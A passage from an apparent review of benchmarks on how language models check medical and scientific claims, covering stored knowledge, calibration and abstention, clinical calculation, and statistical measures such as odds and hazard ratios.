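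Taking the passage from the official label raised accuracy on contraindication questions further, but only by about three points overall. On the 135 questions whose label named the condition, accuracy rose from 40.0% with the ordinary passage to 55.8%, while on the 211 whose label didn't name it, accuracy fell by 4.9 points. Even 55.8% is low when the answer is in the label, since the models were right 87.7% of the time on questions about uses whose label named the answer. Warnings may be harder for the models to interpret than statements of what a drug treats, so missing text is probably not their only problem with safety facts.

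### What small models can show about large ones

The Qwen2.5 models differ mainly in size, so they are useful for studying its effects. Comparing them shows that a larger model can recall much more of one kind of fact but hardly more of another, even for the same drugs, and a single score for "medical knowledge" would hide this difference.

Results from models of up to 14B parameters can't show how much the leading models of 2026 know about contraindications, and extrapolating from them would be a guess. The leading models are probably far larger, have trained on more recent text, and can reason before they answer, which Calderon and colleagues found helps with plain recall. Their developers may also have trained them on drug labels, which are public.

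GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored nearly all the Wikipedia facts that Calderon and colleagues tested, and small models probably lack many more. But Wikipedia doesn't name most of the contraindications in LABEL, so even a model that had stored all of Wikipedia might lack them. Rayeed and colleagues didn't test a frontier model, so it is still unclear whether frontier models have stored these contraindications.

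### Choosing an answer and writing one

In *Healthy LLMs?*, the UK Health Security Agency tested larger models on official advice. Its benchmark, PubHealthBench, contains 8,090 multiple-choice questions based on 687 government documents about topics such as vaccination, food safety and radiation. A language model wrote the questions, each with one correct answer and six wrong ones. About 5.5% of the questions are probably ambiguous or invalid, so the highest realistic score is about 97%.

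For comparison, five people who were not public health specialists answered 600 questions. They could use search engines but not AI, and the researchers encouraged them to spend no more than two minutes on each. They were right 88% of the time. This score represents what a member of the public could achieve with a quick search, so exceeding it does not show that a model matches an expert.

The researchers also asked the models 760 of the questions without the answer options. GPT-4o mini compared each written answer with the guidance and marked it as consistent or not.

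| | Multiple choice | Free answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 92.9% | 59% |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.2% | 71% |
| o1 | 91.8% | 74% |
| Phi-4 14B | 86.8% | 39% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 82.9% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.1% | 19% |
| People with a search engine | 88% | not tested |

Answer options remind the model of the correct answer and let it rule out implausible ones. A claim also contains its own proposed answer, so a model that correctly judges claims about vaccination may still give poor advice when asked an open question on the subject, as the results of Davidson and colleagues suggest.

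Missing knowledge doesn't explain the whole drop. Some answers failed because they added recommendations that aren't in the UK guidance, though omissions and contradictions were more common. Advice that is correct in another country could also be marked wrong. GPT-4.5 had the best multiple-choice score but came well behind o1 on free answers, and a difference in knowledge seems unlikely to explain so large a gap.

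Models scored higher on questions about guidance for the public than on questions about guidance for clinicians (96.1% versus 91.5% for GPT-4.5). They may learn public guidance better because other websites probably repeat it more often, but the clinical questions may also be harder. The newest models tested are from early 2025.

A free-form answer can also score badly without containing anything false. For *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had GPT-5 mini write roughly a million encyclopedia articles from memory, on all kinds of subjects. Where Wikipedia had an article on the same subject, it supported 68.4% of the model's claims, refuted 1.2%, and did neither for the other 30.5%. Some of the claims in that last group must be true, because Wikipedia leaves out a lot. A tester who counted them all as errors would get an error rate about 26 times as high as one who counted only the refuted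 claims.

### Further training on scientific text

Further training on scientific papers might help models that lack scientific facts. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues, June 2026) compared seven models fine-tuned on scientific material with general models. A hallucination is a false or invented statement that a model presents as fact. The study covers 18 models in all, including two commercial ones without a scientific version.

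The researchers collected 2,500 concepts, 500 from each of five fields, mostly from widely cited review articles. Each model wrote a 200-word paragraph about each concept from memory and then listed references. Programs split the paragraphs into single claims and checked what share the review article supported. For eight of the models, they also checked the claims against web search results. Another program looked up the references in a publication database. The table gives the results for each scientific model and the general model it came from. The citation score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model lists enough references that exist. Confidence is the average log-probability that a model assigned to the words it wrote.

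| General model → scientific version | Claims supported by the review | Citation score | Model's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 2 7B → SciTulu 7B | 62.7% → 63.2% | 0.06 → 0.01 | Lower |
| Tulu 2 70B → SciTulu 70B | 65.6% → 65.5% | 0.30 → 0.18 | Higher |
| Llama 3.1 8B → OpenScholar 8B | 65.0% → 62.8% | 0.40 → 0.33 | Lower |
| Qwen2.5 7B → SciLitLLM 7B | 65.2% → 59.8% | 0.25 → 0.21 | Lower |
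| Qwen2.5 14B → SciLitLLM 14B | 66.7% → 60.4% | 0.32 → 0.28 | Higher |
| Qwen3 8B → S1-Base 8B | 67.1% → 60.5% | 0.27 → 0.16 | Lower |
| Qwen3 32B → S1-Base 32B | 66.0% → 60.8% | 0.37 → 0.23 | Higher |

Abu Ahmad and colleagues report effect sizes as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The general models scored higher than the scientific models by 0.15 on claims supported by the review, 0.13 on claims supported by web search and 0.22 on citations. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.15 means that a randomly chosen paragraph from a general model scores higher than one from a scientific model about 54% of the time.

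The largest effect, 0.36, was on confidence. Abu Ahmad and colleagues conclude that scientific models are less confident internally than their general versions but write more assertively. Internal confidence was lower in the four smaller pairs but not in the three larger ones. The differences in assertiveness were very small, at most 0.07 on a six-point scale, and two of the seven scientific models wrote less assertively.

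The measure of factual support is also questionable. It penalizes true claims that the review article doesn't mention, so a model that wrote about more specialized details would lose points without making more mistakes. When people with degrees in the relevant fields judged 958 claims, they agreed with this measure hardly more than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.05). The web-based measure agreed with them more (0.27), but the annotators had seen the same search results. They also agreed only modestly with each other (0.30).

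The result for citations is more solid. All seven scientific models did worse, and the program that checked references agreed with a human on about 90% of a sample. This shows that the fine-tuning made models worse at naming real papers, but not that they had forgotten the science. The models also went through very different kinds of fine-tuning, and the study can't separate their effects.

The results for the medical models that Li and colleagues tested seem to suggest the opposite. MeLLaMA 13B and Meditron 7B were right on 83% and 82% of the one-hop statements, far more than the general open models. But Li and colleagues didn't test the general models these two came from, so some of the difference could have causes other than further training. Together, the two studies suggest that the effect of further training depends on what the training consists of and which facts the test covers.

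### Confidence and declining to answer

A model that lacks a fact can still be useful if it has low confidence in its answer. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model gives each of 100 statements an 80% chance of being true, about 80 of them will be true.

Li and colleagues checked the models' calibration by sorting statements into 20 groups by the probability that a model gave to "true", then counting how many in each group were true. The small general models were overconfident in some ranges and underconfident in others. Meditron was overconfident when it gave probabilities between 40% and 80%, and MeLLaMA came closest to good calibration. Part of the overconfidence may come from the dataset, in which only a quarter of the statements are true. A model that starts from a 50% chance that a statement is true would give many of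 them too high a probability, even if it were well calibrated on statements that people usually make.

Calibration matters for deciding when to abstain, which means declining to give a verdict. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, a wrong one costs w points, and abstaining earns nothing. If the chance of being right is p, answering earns p − w × (1 − p) on average. That is more than zero only if

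p > w / (1 + w)

If the penalty for a wrong answer is one point, the model should answer only when it is more than 50% sure, and if the penalty is nine points, only when it is more than 90% sure. A model that is right only 60% of the time when its stated confidence is 90% will answer when it shouldn't.

A second test in LABEL gave the questions an extra option, "Not enough information to tell". The models had no text to judge, so choosing this option can only sensibly mean that the model doesn't know, which is a form of abstention. The wrong options were diseases related to the right one. The table shows how four models answered 406 contraindication questions. The last column is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

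| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B | 33.0% | 64.0% | 3.0% | −31 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 28.1% | 71.4% | 0.5% | −43 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25.1% | 24.2% | 50.7% | +1 |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 12.8% | 19.7% | 67.5% | −7 |

Granite had the lowest accuracy of the four models, behind one a sixteenth of its size. But it gave far fewer wrong answers than OLMo-2, so a patient might prefer it. Its low accuracy also doesn't prove that it held less knowledge, because it might have gotten some questions right if forced to choose an answer.

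Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, use right minus wrong as their main score. They work at Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Their test has 6,000 difficult questions in six fields, including health and science, each with a short, exact answer. Models work from memory, and the prompt tells them that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. The score runs from −100 to 100:

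score = 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

Partly correct answers and abstentions count as zero. The test also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partly correct answers and abstentions.

When the test came out in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, the score a program would get by declining every question. The best model scored 54 on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 version without the questions that had become too easy. The table breaks down some of the scores. The percentages of wrong answers, and the accuracy of Gemini 4 Carbon, are calculated from the published figures and rounded.

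| Model | Version of the test | Right | Wrong | Partly right or no answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 39% | 49% | 12% | −10 |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 39% | 39% | 22% | 0 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 2025 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2026 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2026 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 |

Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, and Gemini 4 Carbon led the overall ranking because it gave so few wrong answers. Which is better depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. Jackson and colleagues mention a possible future version that would deduct half a point for each wrong answer, and under that rule the two would score about the same. In medicine, where a mistake can be much worse than no answer, Gemini would be further ahead.

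The improvement since 2025 comes from more knowledge as well as more caution. The highest accuracy rose from 39% to 68%, even though the newer version of the test is harder. Models can also become more cautious without becoming less accurate. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate was 51%, compared with 92% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy.

These scores cover all six fields. In November 2025, Grok 4 led in health and also in science, engineering and mathematics. For newer models, Artificial Analysis charts the results by field in colors that run from the worst model to the best. The colors show how a model compares with others in health, but not how many health questions it got right.

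A one-point penalty for wrong answers would not work as well for true-or-false claims, because a model that guesses will be right about half the time and score about the same as one that abstains. Discouraging guesses would require a higher penalty. Accuracy, the usual measure in studies of PubHealth and SciFact, has no penalty.

Models also decline to answer for reasons unrelated to knowledge. On PubHealthBench, GPT-4o refused about 12% of the questions, and its accuracy was 80.7% with refusals counted as wrong and 91.8% with them excluded. Safety filters, which block answers that might help someone do harm, have a similar effect on some newer models. When Artificial Analysis (2026) ran its knowledge test on Claude Fable 5, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered 9% of the questions in its place. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused nearly all questions about biology and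 cybersecurity in tests by another company, Vals AI. Vals AI published one set of scores that included the older model's answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure, so neither set measures what Fable 5 itself knows about biology.

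## Direction, quantity and calculation

Suppose a trial reports that 10 in every 100 patients on a placebo had a heart attack, compared with 8 in every 100 on a new drug. To check the claim that the drug cuts heart attacks by a fifth, a model has to identify that the rate was lower in the drug group. It has to compare amounts in the right units, because a drop of two percentage points is not a drop of 2%. It also has to calculate that 2 is a fifth of 10.

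Quantitative reasoning about a claim consists of following the direction of an effect, comparing amounts and calculating. Statistical interpretation is the separate skill of judging how certain the numbers are, for example whether chance could explain a gap of two patients in 100.

A model can have all of these skills and still give the wrong verdict because it picked the wrong figures, such as those for strokes. Many tests score only the final answer, which doesn't show whether the model picked the wrong figures or made an arithmetic mistake.

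### Following a change in direction

Wadden and colleagues give two SciFact examples that depend on direction. In the table, + means more of something and − means less. Multiplying the two signs in a row gives the effect the enzyme or protein must have on the outcome.

| | Enzyme or protein | Outcome | Implied effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim: inhibiting the enzyme G6PD impairs fat production | − | − | + |
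| Evidence: suppressing 6PGD increased fat production | − | + | − |
| Claim: the protein MVP makes tumors less aggressive | + | − | − |
| Evidence: removing MVP inhibited tumor progression | − | − | + |

In each pair the implied effects are opposite, so SciFact's label is "refutes".

Both sentences of the first pair are about reducing an enzyme, so a model only has to compare the outcomes. Fat production falls according to the claim but rose in the abstract, so the verdict is "refutes". Changing either "increased" to "decreased" in the abstract or "impairs" to "boosts" in the claim would change the verdict to "supports", but making both changes would leave it at "refutes".

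The second pair is harder because the claim is about what MVP does when it is present, while the evidence is about what happens without it. Removing MVP causes a small RNA molecule to build up, which holds the tumor back, so the protein was probably helping the tumor. A model that only matched phrases might wrongly answer "supports", since "inhibiting tumor progression" sounds much like "decrease tumor aggression". To answer correctly, a model has to notice the word "knockout", which means that the researchers removed the protein.

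Multiplying signs this way assumes that removing something has the opposite effect of adding it, which isn't always true. A lack of vitamin C causes scurvy, but extra vitamin C does little for someone who already gets enough. The assumption is reasonable for MVP because the claim is about the protein's normal function, and removing a protein is a common way to find out what it does.

A model that tracks every increase and decrease correctly could still reasonably disagree with the first label, because G6PD and 6PGD are different enzymes. *Glucose-6-phosphate dehydrogenase maintains redox homeostasis and biosynthesis in LKB1-deficient KRAS-driven lung cancer* reports that losing G6PD in one type of lung tumor lowered the activity of genes involved in making fatty acids, and other evidence also suggested that fatty acid production had fallen. This evidence is indirect and comes from one disease,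 but it favors the claim. A model that correctly accepted the claim from memory might therefore be marked wrong.

### Changing a number in the claim

One way to test whether a model's answer depends on a detail is to change the detail and ask again. The organizers of SemEval, a yearly series of language-processing competitions, did this in 2024 with statements about clinical trials.

The statements came from *NLI4CT* (2023), which pairs them with reports of breast cancer trials. The model has to decide whether a section of the report entails or contradicts a statement. The section may cover eligibility, treatment, results or side effects. Some statements compare two trials (*Edinburgh Clinical NLP at SemEval-2024 Task 2*, 2024). The task involves medical knowledge and common sense as well as a lot of quantitative reasoning, so a low score on the original statements wouldn't show that a model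 is bad with numbers.

According to *FZI-WIM at SemEval-2024 Task 2* (2024), the organizers made 5,000 altered statements from 500 originals. Suppose a report lists nausea in 12 of 30 patients, and the original statement is that more than a third had nausea. Changing "more than a third" to "over 33%" barely alters the meaning, so the verdict should stay "entailment". Changing it to "more than half" should turn the verdict into "contradiction". Other changes reworded the statement or added a definition.

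*UniBuc at SemEval-2024 Task 2* (2026) describes the two scores the competition used besides F1. Faithfulness measures how well a model changes its verdict when an edit changes the meaning, and consistency measures how often it keeps its verdict when the meaning stays the same. Neither score is very useful alone. A model that always answers "entailment" gets a perfect consistency score but zero for faithfulness, and a model that is wrong about both the original and the rewording still counts as consistent.

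Each original has about ten altered versions, so a model that misreads one trial report can make the same mistake about ten times. The 5,500 test statements therefore hold much less independent information than 5,500 unrelated statements would.

There appear to be no published results on the altered statements for the leading models of 2026. Liu and colleagues also used trial reports in their tests, but the false claims weren't limited to numbers, so the results don't show how well a model compares amounts.

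### Arithmetic problems as claims

Claims that need little specialized knowledge are useful for testing calculation. In *ThinknCheck*, Rao, Han and Callison-Burch (2026) built GSMClaims, a set of such claims, from GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems. GPT-4o turned each problem into a short document and two claims, one with the right answer and one with an answer that a common mistake would produce. A document might state that a patient takes three tablets a day for 14 days and that a box holds 20. The true claim would be that the patient needs three boxes, and the false one that two are enough.

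There are 2,634 claims, half of them true, so guessing gives about 50%. Rao and colleagues tested only small models:

| Model | Accuracy on GSMClaims |
|---|---|
| MiniCheck 7B | 51.3% |
| ThinknCheck 1B without reasoning | 49.4% |
| ThinknCheck 1B | 52.2% |
| ThinknCheck-Science 1B | 61.0% |

ThinknCheck is a version of Google's Gemma 3 that writes a short explanation before its verdict. On a large collection of ordinary fact-checking data, it had a balanced accuracy of 78.1%, slightly ahead of the 77.4% of MiniCheck, which has seven times as many parameters. On arithmetic claims, both did about as well as random guessing, which would score between 48.1% and 51.9% about 95% of the time on a set this size. A model can apparently become good at fact-checking by comparing wording without being able to check arithmetic.

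ThinknCheck-Science's higher score may be due to memorization. Its training data included 398 examples from GSMClaims, and Rao and colleagues don't mention removing these from the test when they describe it. If the examples were left in, a model that had memorized all 398 and did as well as ThinknCheck on the rest would score 59%.

Rao and colleagues also report a balanced accuracy on SciFact of 64.7% for ThinknCheck and 21.7% for the version without reasoning. They conclude that reasoning helps models handle unfamiliar kinds of claims. But guessing would give 50%, so the lower score suggests that that version often gave unusable answers or mixed up the labels. The comparison probably exaggerates how much reasoning helped.

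### Finding the figures and knowing the formula

In a hospital, the figures needed for a calculation may be scattered across a patient's notes, and the notes seldom include the formula. *MedCalc-Bench* (2024) tests models on 55 calculations that doctors use, such as estimates of kidney function. The model receives a patient's note and a question. Its answer must be within 5% of the reference answer for formulas, and must match it exactly for scores made up of points.

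Zhong, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes*, print the case of an 87-year-old man who weighs 48 kg and has 1.4 mg/dL of creatinine, a waste product, in his blood. His kidneys clear an estimated

(140 − 87) × 48 / (72 × 1.4) = 25.2 mL per minute

A model could get this wrong by misremembering the formula, multiplying incorrectly or using the wrong weight. The question asks for an adjusted weight only if the patient weighs more than the ideal for his height, which is 59.6 kg. A model that used 59.6 instead of 48 would get the wrong result, 31.3, even if its arithmetic was correct.

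*MedCalc-Bench* sorts errors into knowledge, extraction (picking out the figures) and computation, but counts only the earliest error in each answer. A model that often misremembers formulas will therefore seem to make few computation errors.

Giving the model the right figures or the formula separates the steps better. Ocampo Osorio, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models*, did this with two sizes of Qwen2.5 on 1,100 cases:

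| What the model received | Who calculated | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note | Model | 19.6% | 28.7% |
| Note and right figures | Model | 29.2% | 49.8% |
| Note, right figures and formula | Model | 72.0% | 83.5% |
| Note, right figures and formula | A program the model wrote | 75.3% | 90.5% |

For both models, the formula made the largest difference. But the size of each gain depends partly on the order in which the steps are fixed, because an answer is right only if every step is. Suppose the formula, the figures and the arithmetic are each right 70% of the time, independently. All three are right in about 34% of cases (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). Fixing one step raises accuracy by 15 percentage points, fixing a second adds 21 and fixing the third adds 30, although the steps were equally unreliable.

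Arithmetic came last in this experiment, which should have made its gain look large. The gain was only 7 points for the larger model (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 14.6) and 3 points for the smaller one, which could be chance. Arithmetic was therefore probably the smallest of these models' problems. The first row is somewhat too low because the models saw only the first 120 words of each note. Many of the remaining errors involved units. The models converted figures that were already in the right unit, or chose the neighboring band in a scoring table.

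Newer models also benefit from seeing the formula. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (Krohn-Grimberghe, 2026) reports that adding it to the prompt raised GLM-4.6V's accuracy from 51.9% to 81.5%. Krohn-Grimberghe concludes that the test mostly measures memory for formulas and precision in arithmetic, whereas a doctor would look the formula up. Low scores are therefore weak evidence of how well a model reads a patient's notes.

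The highest published scores on the corrected version of the test appear to be 86.7%, for Zhong and colleagues' system, and 86.2%, for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 when it could run programs. In Zhong and colleagues' system, GPT-5.5 looked up each formula and wrote a program for it, and a fine-tuned Qwen3 8B picked the figures from the notes. When GPT-5.5 wrote the programs without looking anything up or correcting its code, the programs gave the right answer in only 74% of cases, even with the right figures.

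Zhong and colleagues sorted the system's 146 errors and found that 80 came from picking the wrong figures and 66 from the programs. In one case, the note mentioned atorvastatin, a drug for high cholesterol. Qwen3 failed to use that background knowledge to infer that the patient had high cholesterol, so a heart risk score came out as 4 instead of 5, even though the program added up the points correctly. In another case, the program searched for "cortisone", found it inside the word "hydrocortisone" and converted the dose of the wrong drug.

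The split between the two kinds of error is approximate. The programs failed on about 56 of the 1,100 cases when given all the right figures, so they can't be the only cause of 66 errors. In at least ten cases, the extracted figures probably counted as correct but differed from the right ones in a way that mattered, such as date format.

Older scores on this test are hard to interpret because many of the reference answers were wrong. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) describes an audit that flagged 279 of the 1,047 original test answers (26.6%) as suspect. *From Scores to Steps* (2025) reports removing 108 faulty or outdated cases. Krohn-Grimberghe found that the code for one clinical score misspelled "liver disease", so no patient received points for having it, and a model that added those points correctly would have lost credit.

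### Checking a number that someone else calculated

The best models of 2026 rarely miscalculate when they have the figures. Judging a claim is a slightly different task because the claim already contains a number, which a model may accept without calculating its own.

*MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026) compared the two tasks using calculations that medical physicists do, for example to set the dose of a radiation machine. Twelve models first solved problems themselves, then checked a colleague's work on problems with the same figures, seeing either every step or only the result. Half of the colleague's calculations contained an error. The models couldn't run programs. The table shows six of the twelve models. A false alarm means that the model rejected a correct calculation.

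| Model | Own calculations right | Errors caught, all steps shown | False alarms, all steps shown | Errors caught, result only | False alarms, result only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% | 100% | 1% | 97% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.3% | 99% | 1% | 99% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 93.7% | 99% | 2% | 99% | 11% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 89.0% | 95% | 42% | 92% | 36% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 84.8% | 96% | 67% | 90% | 85% |
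| gpt-oss-20b | 76.5% | 82% | 5% | 96% | 39% |

Skill in calculation carried over to checking for the strongest models, but less well for the others. Mistral Large 3 calculated better than gpt-oss-20b, but it rejected two thirds of the correct calculations even when every step was shown, while gpt-oss-20b rejected 5%.

Most of the planted errors were large, and 55% of them changed the result by more than a fifth. A smaller error appeared in only one of the problems the models checked, and four of the ten models that saw just the result missed it. Nusrat then tested this error separately on 20 problems. Radiation weakens with the square of the distance from its source. In these problems, the machine's output is known at a point slightly more than 100 cm away, and the tumor is at exactly 100 cm. If the extra distance is 1.5 cm, the physicist must correct by a factor of (101.5/100)² = 1.03.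 Leaving out this correction makes the setting 3% too high.

GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model, applied the correction in 17 of its own 20 calculations. But when a colleague's worksheet left it out, the model accepted the wrong result at least 16 times out of 20. Claude Opus 5.5 applied the correction in all 20 of its own calculations, but accepted 6 of 20 wrong results when given only the result. The prompts stated how exact the answers had to be, so the models had no reason to treat the error as negligible. They probably checked less thoroughly than they calculated. These are small samples of a single error, but they show that a model can be able to do a calculation correctly and still accept a wrong result.

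Claude Sonnet 5.5 had a different problem, a gap in its knowledge of physics that better arithmetic wouldn't fix. In the main test, it left out the correction in 19 of its own 20 calculations of this kind, and in five of those answers it wrote that no correction was necessary.

False alarms matter more when errors are rare. If a share p of all calculations is wrong, and a model catches a share d of the errors and rejects a share f of the correct calculations, then the share of its alarms that are justified is

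p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Given only the result of each calculation, Claude Sonnet 5.5 caught 99% of the errors but also rejected 16 of 150 correct results (10.7%). If one calculation in 100 were wrong, only about 9% of the results it rejected would be errors. For each of the 16 correct results it rejected, it proposed a wrong number as the correction.

Nusrat supplied every figure the models needed and didn't plant errors in those figures, so the results don't show how well the models would find the right numbers in a long study or notice that a colleague had copied the wrong one.

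### Claims that call for an estimate

Sometimes no available text states the number in a claim. For example, a researcher may want to know whether a material that no one has made yet could conduct electricity without resistance at 77 kelvin. The model then has to estimate from similar cases whether this is plausible.

*MATTER-OF-FACT* (Jansen, Hassan and Wang, 2025) contains 8,400 claims of this kind about batteries, semiconductors, superconductors and aerospace materials. A language model wrote the claims from recent papers, in pairs of one true and one infeasible claim. The models being tested may use only information from before each paper appeared, so they have to predict its result. Guessing gives 50% accuracy. The table shows each model's accuracy in its best setup and its accuracy when it could read the paper.

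| Model | All claims | Claims without numbers | Claims with numbers | All claims, with the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 68% | 74% | 61% | 71% |
| o4-mini | 71% | 76% | 63% | 96% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 72% | 78% | 63% | about 100%, on a sample |

The two better models made hardly any mistakes when given the paper, so they could match claims to a text, including claims with numbers. Without the paper, they did 13 to 15 points worse on claims with numbers than on other claims. This makes sense, because general principles may be enough to judge whether a material will become brittle, but not whether a property is 40 or 60 units. Jansen and colleagues don't report how far the false numbers were from the true ones, which also affects how hard such claims are to judge.

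Letting the models write and run simulations didn't help. Claude's accuracy fell from 72% to 63%, and o4-mini's from 71% to 68%.

Jansen and colleagues write that nearly all the claims are solvable, because an expert who checked 100 of them agreed with 93% of the labels, and with 99% after seeing the model's explanations. However, the expert had the papers, and nobody measured how well an expert could predict the results without them, so 72% may be closer to the achievable limit than it looks.

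*SFBench* (Costello, Mayfield and colleagues, 2026) contains 197 claims that ten materials scientists invented, so models are unlikely to have seen them in training. The scientists rated each claim from −2 (almost certainly infeasible) to +2 (almost certainly feasible). The score is a version of kappa that penalizes the square of the distance between the model's rating and the scientists', so an error of four steps counts 16 times as much as an error of one step.

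The experts' agreement with each other was 0.56 at first and 0.74 after those who had written disputed claims revised the wording or their ratings. They had seen the other experts' comments by then, so the second figure overstates how well two experts would agree independently. Costello and colleagues tested o1, o3 and GPT-5 without web search. The newer models did better, but all three remained below the level of agreement between the experts.

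Some SFBench claims contain precise numbers that hardly affect the answer. One such claim is that certain alloys of vanadium, iron, cobalt, nickel and platinum become superconducting at temperatures up to 5.18 kelvin. The expert rated it −2 because iron, cobalt and nickel are magnetic, and magnetism usually destroys this kind of superconductivity. The same argument would apply at 4 or 6 kelvin, so a model needs to know about magnetism to judge the claim but doesn't need to estimate the temperature.

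## Statistical language

Most health studies compare how often something happens in two groups. Researchers can report the comparison as a difference or as a ratio of risks, odds or rates, and they usually add a measure of how easily chance could have produced the result. A model can identify the direction of an effect, calculate correctly and still misjudge a claim because it misread one of these terms.

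### Risks, odds and hazards

Suppose 2 in every 1,000 people have a stroke, compared with 3 in every 1,000 who take a certain drug. These absolute risks, 0.2% and 0.3%, differ by 0.1 percentage points, or one stroke per 1,000 people. The relative risk is the risk with the drug divided by the risk without it, 3/2 = 1.5. A headline writer could describe this result as a 50% rise in risk, while a doctor could describe it to a patient as one extra stroke per 1,000 people.

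The odds of an event are the number of people who have it divided by the number who don't. An odds ratio compares the odds in two groups:

odds ratio = (3 / 997) / (2 / 998) = 1.502

For rare events, the odds ratio is almost the same as the relative risk. For common events, it is further from 1:

| | Risk without treatment | Risk with treatment | Difference | Relative risk | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
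| Rare event | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.1 points | 1.5 | 1.50 |
| Common event | 40% | 60% | 20 points | 1.5 | 2.25 |

A claim that the treatment makes the common event "2.25 times as likely" would be wrong, even though 2.25 is the number in the study.

A hazard is the rate at which an event happens among people who haven't had it yet, and a hazard ratio compares the hazards of two groups. Suppose that each month 10% of the patients who are still ill recover in one group and 1% in the other, so the hazard ratio is about 10. After a year, 72% of the first group and 11% of the second have recovered, a ratio of 6.3. The ratio of recoveries falls over time because the first group has fewer patients who are still ill.

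### What chance could explain

Three strokes against two could easily be chance. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of values that fit the data reasonably well. More exactly, if researchers repeated a study many times and its assumptions held, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. For a relative risk based on a cases among n people and b cases among m people, the limits are approximately

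relative risk × e^(±1.96 × √(1/a − 1/n + 1/b − 1/m))

If 3 of 1,000 people taking a drug have strokes, compared with 2 of 1,000 people not taking it, the relative risk is 1.5 with a 95% confidence interval of 0.25 to 9.0, so the drug might prevent most strokes or cause many. With 300 and 200 strokes in groups of 100,000, the relative risk is still 1.5, but the interval narrows to 1.25 to 1.79.

The p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least this large if the drug had no effect. It is about 0.66 in the small study and far below 0.001 in the large one. By convention, a result is statistically significant if p is below 0.05. For a ratio, this usually means the 95% interval excludes 1.

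*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, lists common misreadings. One is to treat the p-value as the probability that there is no effect, although its calculation assumes that there is none. Another is to read a p-value above 0.05 as "no effect". The small study's p-value was above 0.05, but its results can't rule out a ninefold increase in strokes. To show that a difference is negligible, researchers must decide beforehand how small a difference they would ignore, and then test whether the true difference is smaller.

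Nor does significance measure size. The large study is highly significant, but the drug still adds only one stroke per 1,000 people.

### A hazard ratio of 9.29

One of SciFact's claims is "Bariatric surgery improves resolution of diabetes." The evidence comes from the abstract of *Bariatric Surgery in the United Kingdom* (Douglas, Bhaskaran and colleagues, 2015), which reports a strong association between weight-loss surgery and the resolution of type 2 diabetes, with a hazard ratio of 9.29 (95% interval 6.84 to 12.62). SciFact labels this evidence "supports", and Wadden and colleagues explain that a hazard ratio above 1 with 95% confidence indicates improvement.

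The interval is far from 1, so chance is not a plausible explanation. But a hazard ratio above 1 means only that the event happened at a higher rate after surgery, which is good here because the event is recovery. If the event were death, a ratio of 9.29 would be evidence against surgery. Wadden and colleagues' explanation works for this claim but would be dangerous as a general rule.

The same study has results of both kinds. The relative risks and odds ratios in the table are calculated from its counts.

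| Event | With surgery | Without surgery | Relative risk | Odds ratio | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes resolved | 321 of 1,113 | 47 of 1,175 | 7.2 | 9.7 | 9.29 (6.84–12.62) |
| New high blood pressure | 79 of 2,444 | 219 of 2,498 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.35 (0.27–0.45) |
| Heart attack | 5 of 3,618 | 18 of 3,732 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.28 (0.10–0.74) |
| Wrist fracture | 27 of 3,486 | 18 of 3,566 | 1.53 | 1.54 | 1.56 (0.86–2.84) |
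| Death | 53 of 3,714 | 50 of 3,774 | 1.08 | 1.08 | 0.97 (0.66–1.43) |

A claim that diabetes resolved in nine times as many surgery patients would be wrong, because the shares were 28.8% and 4.0%. The hazard ratio for heart attacks implies a 72% lower rate, but the absolute difference was only about 3 in 1,000. For deaths, the relative risk is slightly above 1 and the hazard ratio slightly below 1, probably in part because follow-up was a little longer after surgery. A model that checked only whether a ratio was above or below 1 could reach opposite verdicts about the same deaths, though the interval shows that neither would be justified.

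The abstract also states that the study detected no association between surgery and fractures. This doesn't support a claim that surgery leaves fracture risk unchanged, because the interval for wrist fractures ranges from a 14% decrease in risk to almost a tripling.

### From "associated with" to "improves"

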